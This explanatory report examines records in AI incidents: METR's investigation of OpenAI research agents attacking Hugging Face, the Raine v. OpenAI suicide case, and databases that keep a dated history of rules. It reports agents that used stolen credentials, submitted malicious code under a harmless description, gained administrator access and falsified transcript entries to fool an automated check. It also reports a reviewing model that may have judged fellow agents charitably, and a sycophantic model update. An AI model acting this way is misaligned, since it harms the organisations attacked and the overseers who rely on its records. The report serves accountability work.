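OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version had over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so it paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also removed some quantities and part of the explanation of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

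Critics objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95 per cent of the activity and had to return for more material. The report largely supports this. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not run the research model, but they read, or had software read, more than a thousand of its transcripts. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

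The investigation was originally planned as a single two-day visit. By the end of that visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August they asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take substantial time. On the second visit, the investigators picked 15 messages about the attack and could match only three to transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them.

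The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, so even an honest report published after the second visit would have missed the tampering. They also discovered then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project, was the name of an agent. METR's appendix describes what each draft lacked, which lets readers tell roughly what the investigators knew on 1, 7 and 19 August.

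### Questions the missing records left open

Some gaps came from lost data and others from the agreed scope.

| What the investigators lacked | What they could not establish |
|---|---|
| The research model | What caused agents to join the attack, and what would have stopped them |
| Transcripts from May and, with one exception, from 26 June to 6 July | How the behaviour began, and whether it belonged to a broader pattern |
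| Records from after 13 July | What agents did inside OpenAI's own network that week, and whether they altered evidence there |
| Full details of the model's training | Whether training agents to work in teams led them to obey strangers |
| Stretches of transcript lost when machines reset, and some endings | Whether any agent had wiped part of its record on purpose, and how some runs ended |
| Exact times of actions | The order of some events close together |
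| OpenAI's alerts and staff decisions | When OpenAI could have stopped the agents |

The investigators partly reconstructed the missing times by finding moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimating the times in between. When they hid a known time and predicted it from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

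The public has only OpenAI's own account of its alerts and decisions. According to the company's technical report, on 27 June responders linked unusual network activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not necessary. The leaders of the incident response still did not know about the board on 5 and 6 July, according to the same report. An outside investigator would want the alert, the advice and the names of those who received them, each with its recorded time, but all of this was outside METR's scope.

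Some of the missing evidence may still exist. OpenAI told the investigators that a fresh installation of the affected software on 6 July had erased the earlier message board. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company took the old installation offline on 5 July and preserved its storage, which presumably includes the old messages. METR saw no records of board activity between 26 June and 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps in the incident happened in that period.

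The surviving copy of the newer board shows it as it stood on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it. To establish what the board contained on 11 July, an investigator would need a history of changes that the agents could not edit. METR found only failed attempts to delete messages and thought it unlikely that the board had been materially altered.

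At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false entries. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool an automated check of their transcripts that OpenAI was not running. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Still, hashing these transcripts or putting them in a tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system stored them. Detecting them requires a second record of what the machine executed, made outside the agent's reach.

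### Why the transcripts could not settle the cause

Investigators can describe what an agent did from its transcript alone, but to find out why, they have to rerun the model with something changed, as Anthropic did when it resampled its own transcripts.

One agent justified continuing the attack with the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two reasons, that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too. Either might have been enough, or neither might have mattered, since Anthropic's experiments showed that a model's written reasons can be a poor guide to what changes its behaviour. The investigators didn't have the research model, so they could report only that such reasoning was common. With the model, they could have resampled from that point, first with the other agents' messages removed and then with a task that had a solution.

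According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that hopeless tasks contributed. But agents stuck on hopeless tasks probably also ran for longer, which gave them more time to come across the board, and the two effects cannot be separated using the transcripts alone.

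In its one relevant experiment, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI did not name the model in its post. It also reviewed its training runs and concluded that unauthorised communication probably began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Both findings may well be right, but no outsider has been able to check them. The encrypted weights presumably still exist, so the tests remain possible as long as OpenAI keeps them.

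### Using a model that took part in the attack

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not have read them all in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and write up its findings, which came to over a thousand pages. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" on X.

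Some problems with Sol's analysis would have arisen with any model. Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Other problems are more worrying because Sol was also a suspect. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

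METR did not notice Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as out of bounds, and reading about that activity might have made it more inclined to do so again. This matters less for the number of messages on the board, which comes mostly from simple text patterns that people can inspect. But the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on Sol's judgement, and a charitable reviewer would tend to reach that conclusion. An early search for deception also missed all the falsified entries.

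A model from another developer would not share Sol's training, though it might have some of the same biases. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send raw reasoning to a competitor's servers, but it could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. Investigators should keep a run manifest for the analysis too, so that others can repeat the searches later with a better or more trustworthy model.

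### Hugging Face's own records

Hugging Face investigated the attack with an open-weight model before it knew who the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how analysis agents used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack material. It then switched to the open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company.

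On 28 July Hugging Face published a second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which technology blogger Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed". Fortune (2026) reported that it was 23 pages long and that OpenAI had contributed to it. METR relied on Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the intrusion.

OpenAI's agents did not write Hugging Face's logs, so an agent that falsified its own transcript did not change the record of the commands that arrived. The logs and transcripts could also be checked against each other. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing it then. But the logs were not enough to identify the model. A bitemporal record would have listed the attacker as "unknown model" from 16 July and as "OpenAI models" from about 20 July, with both entries covering the same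 days of attack.

Investigators could not determine the agents' motive from the logs either. OpenAI first wrote that the models were looking for test solutions. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. In its August post, OpenAI also discussed the scoring but still named looking up solutions as a primary driver. Readers can compare the two accounts only because someone outside OpenAI read the transcripts.

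### How much access outsiders need

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. That should ease the problem that took up most of August, when the investigators depended on OpenAI staff to choose and assemble the data. Anthropic's agreement on its own four incidents also lets METR look at transcripts from outside the period in question, which OpenAI's terms did not allow. Employee-level access would still not have solved everything at OpenAI, because employees there had also lost access to the research model.

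OpenAI had good reasons for some limits. It had just seen the research model drive a break-in at another company, so restricting access to the model was sensible. Training details are valuable to competitors, and the transcripts contained live credentials and other organisations' data. But these are mostly reasons to control what investigators publish and where they work, and the investigators were already reading unredacted reasoning on OpenAI's premises. For resampling, OpenAI could run the model on an isolated machine with simulated tools, as Anthropic did. Letting outsiders query an internal model would not have been new for OpenAI either. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning.

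These reasons do not explain the end date, 13 July, which OpenAI chose because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. This is a fair boundary for an inquiry into that attack, but it leaves out the six days when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Platformer asked what had happened after that and answered, "We don't know". OpenAI may have a reassuring answer, but outsiders can neither confirm it nor rule out alarming theories. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were already demanding more details in July.

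METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they considered that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. A developer that can withhold the next invitation can influence a report without redacting anything, and only a duty to admit investigators would remove that pressure.

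At a minimum, investigators should be able to choose the dates and run the searches themselves. They also need exact times for each action, a preserved checkpoint with a safe place to run it, and the developer's own alerts and decisions. If the developer withholds any of these, the investigators should be free to say what was withheld and which question that leaves unanswered.

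## Raine v. OpenAI: which model and which rules were in force

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide on 11 April at age 16. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for schoolwork and later to talk about ending his life. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's invitation and read transcripts the company supplied, whereas Adam's parents found his conversations by searching his devices after his death. Much of the Raines' case concerns OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT on self-harm. During the seven months of conversations, OpenAI published new rules and updated the model several times, so a court may have to establish which version of each applied when.

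### The claims and OpenAI's answer

The Raines amended their complaint on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). The *First Amended Complaint* contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines allege that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users talking. They say the rules had required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject at all since 2022. On 8 May 2024, they allege, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model to stay in such conversations instead. They allege that on 12 February 2025, 58 days before Adam's death, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. In a one-page press summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the plaintiffs' side wrote that this evidence moved the case "from reckless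 indifference to intentional misconduct". The dates of the rules therefore affect how serious the alleged wrong is.

On 25 November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The case was then still at the pleading stage, in which each side sets out what it intends to prove, and no court had decided between the two accounts. Other families have since sued in the same court. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), prepared in June 2026, contains the same seven claims.

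### Rules and model updates by date

The rules in dispute come mostly from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification. OpenAI released the first version, *Model Spec* (2024), on 8 May 2024 and the second, *Model Spec* (2025), on 12 February 2025. A further *Model Spec* (2025) is dated 11 April 2025, the day Adam died. The dates of most model updates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a running list on its help site.

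| Date | Event | Published rule text on self-harm | Conversations under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2024 | Behaviour guidelines (the Raines' dating) | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | No |
| 8 May 2024 | First Model Spec | "must not encourage or enable self-harm"; "should not change or quit the conversation" | No |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o launch | Text of 8 May 2024 | No |
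| 12 August 2024 | GPT-4o update | Text of 8 May 2024 | No |
| 3 September 2024 | GPT-4o update | Text of 8 May 2024 | They began that month |
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o update for paying users | Text of 8 May 2024 | Yes |
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o update | Text of 8 May 2024 | Yes |
| 12 February 2025 | Second Model Spec | Same ban on encouraging or enabling; "should never change or quit the conversation" | Yes |
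| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o update | Text of 12 February 2025 | Yes |
| 11 April 2025 | New Model Spec | Same wording as in February | Last day |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Text of 11 April 2025 | No |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to withdraw that update | Text of 11 April 2025 | No |
| 27 October 2025 | New Model Spec | Guidance extended to signs of delusions and mania | No |

The first row is the least certain, because OpenAI may have published the 2022 guidelines after July of that year. Adam's last conversation was in the early hours of 11 April, and we cannot tell from the date alone whether the new version was public by then. In this case it makes no difference, because the two versions have the same wording on self-harm and mental health.

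The November update went only to paying users. Adam had a paid subscription, but an investigator would need its start date to know whether that update reached him in November or later.

### The plaintiffs' reading and the published text

The published versions support part of the Raines' account. OpenAI dropped the instruction to refuse, told the model to stay in conversations about mental health, and strengthened "should not" to "should never" in February 2025. That version does not list self-harm as disallowed content. The Raines also cite clinicians who wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 recommending that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and referring the user to other people.

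The Raines read the 2022 guidelines as requiring refusal of *any* discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote is about requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. It is unclear whether it covers a teenager describing his own despair.

They also describe the instruction to stay in the conversation as primary and the ban on encouraging self-harm as secondary. OpenAI ranked them the other way round. In the 2024 version, the ban is a rule that neither developers nor users can override, while the instruction to stay is a default that they can. In February 2025, the ban had the highest level of authority and the guidance on mental health had a lower one. The ban was still there in full under its own heading, as the complaint acknowledges and TIME reported, but the press summary goes further than the complaint and describes it as downgraded to an instruction to take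 care in risky situations.

The complaint assigns a rule to the wrong period. It lists a ban on asking users to clarify their intent among the contradictions that OpenAI allegedly wrote into its rules in the rush to launch GPT-4o in May 2024. That ban appears in the February 2025 version, in a section on illicit behaviour. The 2024 version tells the model to ask when a request is markedly unclear. Anyone working back from the later text could easily make this mistake, and an as-of query for May 2024 would prevent it.

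If the Raines' quotations from the conversations are accurate, some of ChatGPT's replies broke the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm that has been in every version of the published rules since May 2024, so the rules alone cannot explain those replies. An investigator also has to ask what OpenAI had trained the model to do, and what the company did when the model failed to do it.

### What OpenAI trained the model on

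Publishing a specification does not by itself change a deployed model's weights. In the first Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it drew on documentation the company had used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later, so its first version was very unlikely to have been trained on the Model Spec. It may have been trained on the older documentation, which may or may not have included the instruction to stay in the conversation. OpenAI could therefore have stopped training models to refuse well before the Model Spec was published, or some time after.

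The February 2025 version raises the same difficulty. In it, OpenAI wrote that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and that a model should follow the version used in its own training, ignoring earlier and later ones. A model in use in March 2025 could therefore have been correctly following the 2024 text. In a later post, OpenAI called the specification partly a description of its models and partly a target for them, so a sentence about what the assistant does may describe behaviour that no model had yet learned.

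The release notes list no update to GPT-4o between 29 January and 27 March 2025. If the list is complete, the February text could have affected Adam's conversations before 27 March only through January weights trained on an early draft or through new instructions in the system prompt. OpenAI has published nothing that settles whether either happened.

This weakens an argument based on timing. The Raines say that after the February change Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. According to the press summary, the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 per cent over the same months. These figures are consistent with the Raines' account, but also with an effect of the January update, or with a teenager whose condition was getting worse for other reasons. OpenAI could test the effect of the updates by running the stored checkpoints from November,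 January and March on the same stretches of conversation, much as Anthropic resampled its own transcripts.

Outsiders can study the gap between a specification and a model's behaviour only while they can still query the model. *SpecEval* (2025) examines whether anyone can measure how closely models follow their makers' specifications. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It left developer access unchanged at that time, but the exact weights that Adam used may now exist only in OpenAI's storage.

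### What OpenAI enforced

A company can also enforce its rules outside the model, with filters that scan messages, staff who review accounts or software that ends a chat. In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI noted that it might take such precautions against misuse, but said they were beyond the document's scope. Readers therefore cannot tell from the specification whether any filter was running.

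The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image but never stopped a conversation. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and gave the last image Adam uploaded a score of zero. The passage with these figures does not explain how the plaintiffs obtained them. If OpenAI's system stored the scores at the time, they show what the software detected and when. If someone later ran the saved messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, the scores show only what the tool would have detected on that later date. The two sets of scores would describe the same messages but have different recorded times, and only scores stored at the time are evidence of a warning that OpenAI had and did not act on.

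The complaint also quotes an OpenAI post, published on the day of the lawsuit, which acknowledged that parts of the company's safety training may degrade as a single conversation grows longer. It cites tests from the documentation for GPT-5, a later model, in which GPT-4o responded correctly to every request for self-harm instructions made in a single question, but in only 73.5 per cent of cases over several turns. The complaint does not give the version of GPT-4o used for either figure.

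The 100 or more referrals in OpenAI's answer are compatible with all of this. Every version published since May 2024 has included an instruction to offer crisis resources where appropriate, so the referrals suggest that the model often followed that instruction. They do not show whether other replies broke the ban on encouraging self-harm.

Even the full conversations are an incomplete record of what the model was shown. OpenAI notes in the Model Spec that ChatGPT cuts the history of very long conversations, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. GPT-4o also had a memory feature, on by default, that stored personal details and added them to later chats. Some of the input ChatGPT assembled for each reply may survive, partly because a court in a separate copyright case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs.

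For a message that Adam sent on, say, 20 March 2025, outsiders could fill in only part of a run manifest:

| Part of the manifest | What outsiders can establish | What only OpenAI could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Model Spec of 12 February 2025 | Nothing further |
| Weights | GPT-4o, probably as updated on 29 January | Identifier of the checkpoint that answered |
| Rules used in training | General statements that models do not fully reflect the specification | The version or internal guidelines used for that checkpoint |
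| System prompt | Nothing official | The text, with the hours when it was in use |
| What the model was shown | The messages visible in Adam's account | The full input, including memory and after any cuts |
| Enforcement | The plaintiffs' figures | Scores stored that day, the thresholds, and any action taken |

### The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering two weeks after Adam's death, so it falls outside the period of his conversations. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, but its public release notes date the withdrawal to the 29th, a day late.

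The Raines nevertheless quote OpenAI's explanation of this episode, including its admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive and disingenuous, as evidence about the product Adam used. In the full statement, which a user copied into OpenAI's community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the admission begins with the words "in this update", and Adam never received a reply from the updated weights.

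The admission may still be relevant to the case. In the same statement, OpenAI said that it shapes its models with both the Model Spec and user signals, such as thumbs-up ratings. If it trained the earlier updates on the same signals, the versions that Adam used may have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI knew of the risk, since the February specification refers to a section titled "Don't be sycophantic". However, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". That was presumably the 27 March version, which would have answered Adam in his last two weeks. Tests on the stored weights could measure how balanced it was.

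The episode also shows that the name "GPT-4o" does not identify a specific version of the model. OpenAI said that by early May 2025 it had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, the later phase of training that shapes a model's behavior. Its release notes list six dated updates between August 2024 and April 2025, and OpenAI has not explained which one it left out. Developers who wanted the March weights had to request "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that OpenAI moved from one set of weights to the next. The company planned to bring the March changes to a dated model later.

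### Changed instructions in Grok

Developers can also change a chatbot's behaviour without altering its weights, as happened with Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process. It then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could see each change.

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, some of them praising Hitler. A few days later, xAI said that an update to the code around the model had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

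xAI had been publishing its prompts for nearly eight weeks by the time of the July incident, but a public file of prompts is reliable only if the running software loads its instructions from that file and nowhere else. Instructions that another part of the code inserts may never appear there. OpenAI discloses less. Its release notes announce some changes to system prompts, such as one for GPT-4o in May 2025 and one for GPT-5.2 in January 2026, without giving the text. For the months of Adam's conversations, the public therefore has no official record of what the system prompt told GPT-4o about self-harm, if it told it anything.

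### What a public change history proves

A dated archive is good evidence that a developer had published a particular text by a particular day, especially if other people kept copies. In this case the archive has helped both sides. The plaintiffs could link to the February 2025 rules in their press summary, so anyone can compare the plaintiffs' description with the original. OpenAI would find it hard to deny that the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was its stated rule on the day Adam died.

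The current version alone would mislead a reader because it includes changes made after Adam was using ChatGPT. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and revised its guidance on teenagers again in August 2026. The plaintiffs' press summary made the opposite error. It described the guidelines from the time of his death as unchanged in October 2025, although OpenAI had published a revised version on 12 September with new levels of authority and a new style of refusal.

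The history of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is also spread over several places. According to its description on GitHub, the archive there begins with the second release, so a reader has to find the 2024 version elsewhere. In February 2025 OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post for every update. The release notes cover changes to the specification from September 2025 onwards, but not the February or April 2025 versions.

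None of these records proves what was running. For example, on 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking on two of its settings, and by mistake it shortened a third. OpenAI disclosed the mistake in a release note dated 4 February. In a bitemporal record, the change to the third setting would be valid from 10 January and recorded from 4 February. For the 25 days in between, anyone relying on the public notes would have had the wrong value. OpenAI corrected the record in this case, but a mistake that nobody notices would never appear in it.

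To connect a published rule to a particular answer, a developer needs a run manifest for that answer and a record of which version of the specification it used to train each set of weights. Researchers are working on ways to prove which weights produced an answer, but until developers adopt one, outsiders will have to trust the developer's log. Even an accurate log could show only that OpenAI had trained the model on the ban. An investigator would still have to read the replies to find out whether the model followed the ban in a months-long conversation.

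## Quipu: a database that keeps the history of its rules

In the Raine case, anyone who wants the rules for a given day has to look them up in a public archive, which doesn't connect them to particular replies. *Quipu*, a paper Steve Brown published in August 2026, describes a database that stores rules and the decisions made under them together, with dates for both. AI agents write the facts. The database tests each new fact against the rules, accepts it only if it passes, and records the result with a date. An investigator can therefore find out which rules applied when an agent made an entry, and run the test again.

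### Datomic and XTDB

Brown names two older databases as forerunners. Datomic, first released in 2012, stores every fact in five parts: an entity, an attribute, a value, the transaction that entered it, and a mark showing whether the fact was added or withdrawn. Datomic's documentation illustrates a correction with an election. One transaction records Dewey as the winner. The next withdraws that entry, adds Truman, and includes a note that it corrects the first. Both entries stay in the database, so an as-of query can return either answer.

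Datomic sets the time of each transaction itself, so its built-in history covers only recorded time. *Datomic* (2017), a blog post about this limit, gives the example of readers who "like" articles while their phones are offline. When a phone reconnects, the database records the likes with the time of upload, and nobody can backdate them. Developers have to store the event time as a separate attribute. An investigator who treated Datomic's own dates as event dates would misdate every late entry.

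XTDB keeps both dates for every table. In an example from XTDB's documentation, Mike reports on 13 August that he will move house on 1 September. His address has the same three-row pattern as the shop's refund window, although the shop entered its change late and Mike reported his early. *Launching XTDB v2* (Taylor, 2025) traces the design to a 1985 paper by Richard Snodgrass and to the team's work on trading and risk systems at investment banks. The first preview came out in April 2019 and the stable second version in June 2025.

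A company could already store its refund window in an XTDB table. Brown's complaint is about what the database itself acts on: the rules it enforces on new entries, the labels that mark some data as more trustworthy, and its decisions to accept or refuse. According to Brown, conventional bitemporal databases keep only the latest version of these, so nobody can look up what was allowed on a past day.

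### Rules stored as facts

Quipu is a knowledge graph, a database that holds facts as links between things. If the shop from the refund case kept its rule there, the entry in the fact log might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | The shop's refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The thing the fact is about | Rule on refusing refunds |
| Attribute | The property described | Test |
| Value | The content | "Is the purchase more than 30 days old?" |
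| Graph | The part of the database the fact belongs to | Shop policy |
| Transaction | A number that leads to the time of entry, the writer and the source | Entered on 1 January by the policy team |
| Valid interval | When the fact holds in the world | From 1 January, no end |
| Operation | Whether the entry adds, ends or hides a fact | Add |

Each rule consists of a yes-or-no query, the type of record it applies to, and an effect, such as refusing the write or requiring a person's approval. Because rules are stored as ordinary facts, amending one adds entries and leaves the old ones in place.

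Quipu's operation for ending a fact closes its valid interval, and its operation for hiding a fact removes it from a combined view without changing the underlying data. *TGMS*, the agent database whose as-of queries conceal later closing dates, has separate operations for a fact that stopped being true and an entry that was wrong from the start. Brown lists no separate operation for mistakes, so an investigator using Quipu might have to infer from the dates whether a fact had stopped being true or had always been wrong.

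Trust labels also have both dates. Each graph can carry labels for freshness, trust, durability and policy. When a query combines several graphs, the result is only as trusted as the least trusted one. An expired label counts as missing. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot combined an outsider's email with a company's private data. If both had been in a store like this, an investigator could check what trust label the email had when Copilot read it. The labels do not control access, though. A minimum trust level can block a query, but it does not hide any rows.

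### What happens when an agent writes a fact

1. The agent submits its facts with its identity and the chain of people or agents that delegated the task. Quipu allows only what every link in that chain has permission to do.
2. Quipu stages the facts, which means that it adds them provisionally and can still return to the earlier state.
3. It finds the rules for the types of record involved and tests them against the database as it would look with the new facts included.
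4. It keeps the facts if the rules hold and undoes the write if they do not.
5. In a separate transaction, it stores a signed verdict that contains the rule, the record concerned, the outcome, the agent and its chain of delegation, and a hash of the evidence.

In the third step, Quipu tests the rules on the old and new entries together, which catches faults that don't appear in any single entry. For example, an entry that gives an item a second location may be well formed on its own but break a rule that allows each item only one.

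The verdict needs its own transaction because undoing a refused write would otherwise also erase the record of the refusal. Brown later added the agent's identity to the signed part, after an outside benchmark showed that the store did not record who had been refused.

A signature shows whether someone has altered a verdict, but not whether someone has deleted one. Quipu also records no verdicts unless it has a signing key. An investigator who finds no verdicts for March would have to check whether the store had a key then before concluding that no rule ran.

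When a rule requires approval, Quipu refuses the first attempt and creates a request with an expiry date. A person then approves that exact evidence, identified by its hash, and the agent tries again. This leaves a dated record of what the person approved, which would help if the action later caused harm.

### The Census benchmark

Brown tested the store with Census, a scripted run in which simple programs, not language models, act as three record-keepers writing to three districts. The script contains four rules, 100 clean writes and six planted faults. All random choices come from one seed, so a repeat run produces identical files. All six faults got into the store with the checks off, and none did with the checks on.

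Midway through, the script amended one rule. At the end, Quipu replayed the 56 decisions it had recorded:

| Recorded decisions | Replayed with the rules and data of the time | Judged by the amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 approvals | All 50 approved again | All 50 judged violations |
| 6 denials | Rules in force confirmed for all 6, outcome not re-derived | Not reported |

The 50 false violations show that an auditor with only the latest rule can wrongly flag earlier decisions, but they don't measure how often this would happen, because none of the earlier records happened to satisfy the amendment in Brown's script. Most real amendments would presumably change the verdict on only some decisions.

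The approvals test only part of the design. The script amended the rule for the future, and Brown does not describe any change that staff entered late and backdated, so a history with recorded time alone would have got all 50 right. Explaining the refund refused on 10 March requires both dates, and Census has no case like it.

Quipu could not re-derive the six denials because it had discarded the attempted writes. The verdict records who tried and which rule stopped them, but not the full content of the attempt. *TGMS* instead logs every attempted write. In Brown's design, the missing content would have to come from the agent's own trace, which is a weak source if the agent can edit it, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. But refused content may be private or malicious, so a company could have good reasons to keep it out of its main database.

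Brown also ran the results through the checker from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), the paper from which Quipu takes the form of its rules. *SARC* proposes writing an agent's constraints as explicit objects that software can enforce and audit. The checker agreed with every verdict but reported 168 discrepancies, all about rules that Quipu had not run because they did not apply to the record. When Brown added entries stating that those rules had not been triggered, the checker passed everything. An investigator with only the original records would have to work out whether Quipu had skipped a rule because it was irrelevant or because of a fault.

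### Whether the system erred or the rule moved

To judge a past action fairly, an investigator may have to compare it with three versions of the rule: the one on file when the agent acted, the one now known to have applied that day, and the current one.

| Rule on file at the time | Rule now known to have applied | Today's rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Followed | Followed | No fault |
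| Followed | Followed | Broken | The rule moved after the action |
| Followed | Broken | Either | The agent followed the record, and the record was wrong |
| Broken | Broken | Followed | The agent erred, and a later amendment hides it |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | The agent erred |

Census covers the second row, and the refused refund belongs in the third. The fourth row is more worrying than either because it could lead investigators to clear a system that was at fault. The company under investigation usually controls the rules and may have loosened one after the incident, for good reasons or bad. Anyone who then checked the action against the current text would find nothing wrong.

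*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of an audit. A claim such as "the agent followed the refund policy" is auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who supplies them, and how to decide the claim from those records. If a necessary record is missing, the audit should return "undecidable" and name that record. Quipu's audit similarly distinguishes a record that breaks a rule from one that is too incomplete to judge.

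Data can change over time, just as rules can. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) describes a test in which an engineer asks an agent about an ongoing service failure. At 19:05 the correct answer is "acknowledged", with three entries in the timeline and no known cause. Testers usually compare answers with the final state of the data, where the failure is resolved and the timeline has ten entries, so they would mark this answer wrong.

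Sahu and Arora, who work at Microsoft, rebuild the earlier state from the final one. Their software removes entries dated after 19:05 and blanks fields that had no value yet. Where dates aren't enough, a language model infers the earlier status or rewrites text that mentions later events. This is a sensible way to test agents on invented data, but it would be poor evidence in an investigation because part of the reconstructed record would be a model's guess. They list as an open problem how to check that a rebuilt state is faithful.

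### VeriWeave Govern

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) puts checks between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software, with no language model, tests it against the company's policies and any evidence they require, such as an approved change ticket. The software then allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Prohibitions outrank permissions, and an action that matches no rule goes to review.

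Each response includes a hash of the whole set of policies in use. To replay an old decision, the software combines the old request with the policies that match the old hash, while new requests go to the current set. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish this historical replay from re-execution, in which today's software runs on saved inputs. In an incident investigation, historical replay shows whether the decision was right under the policies of the time, and re-execution shows whether the company has since fixed the fault.

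The Quipu paper also suggests re-running saved cases before a new policy takes effect and listing every decision that would change. An investigator could make the same comparison after an amendment to find which past decisions would come out differently under it.

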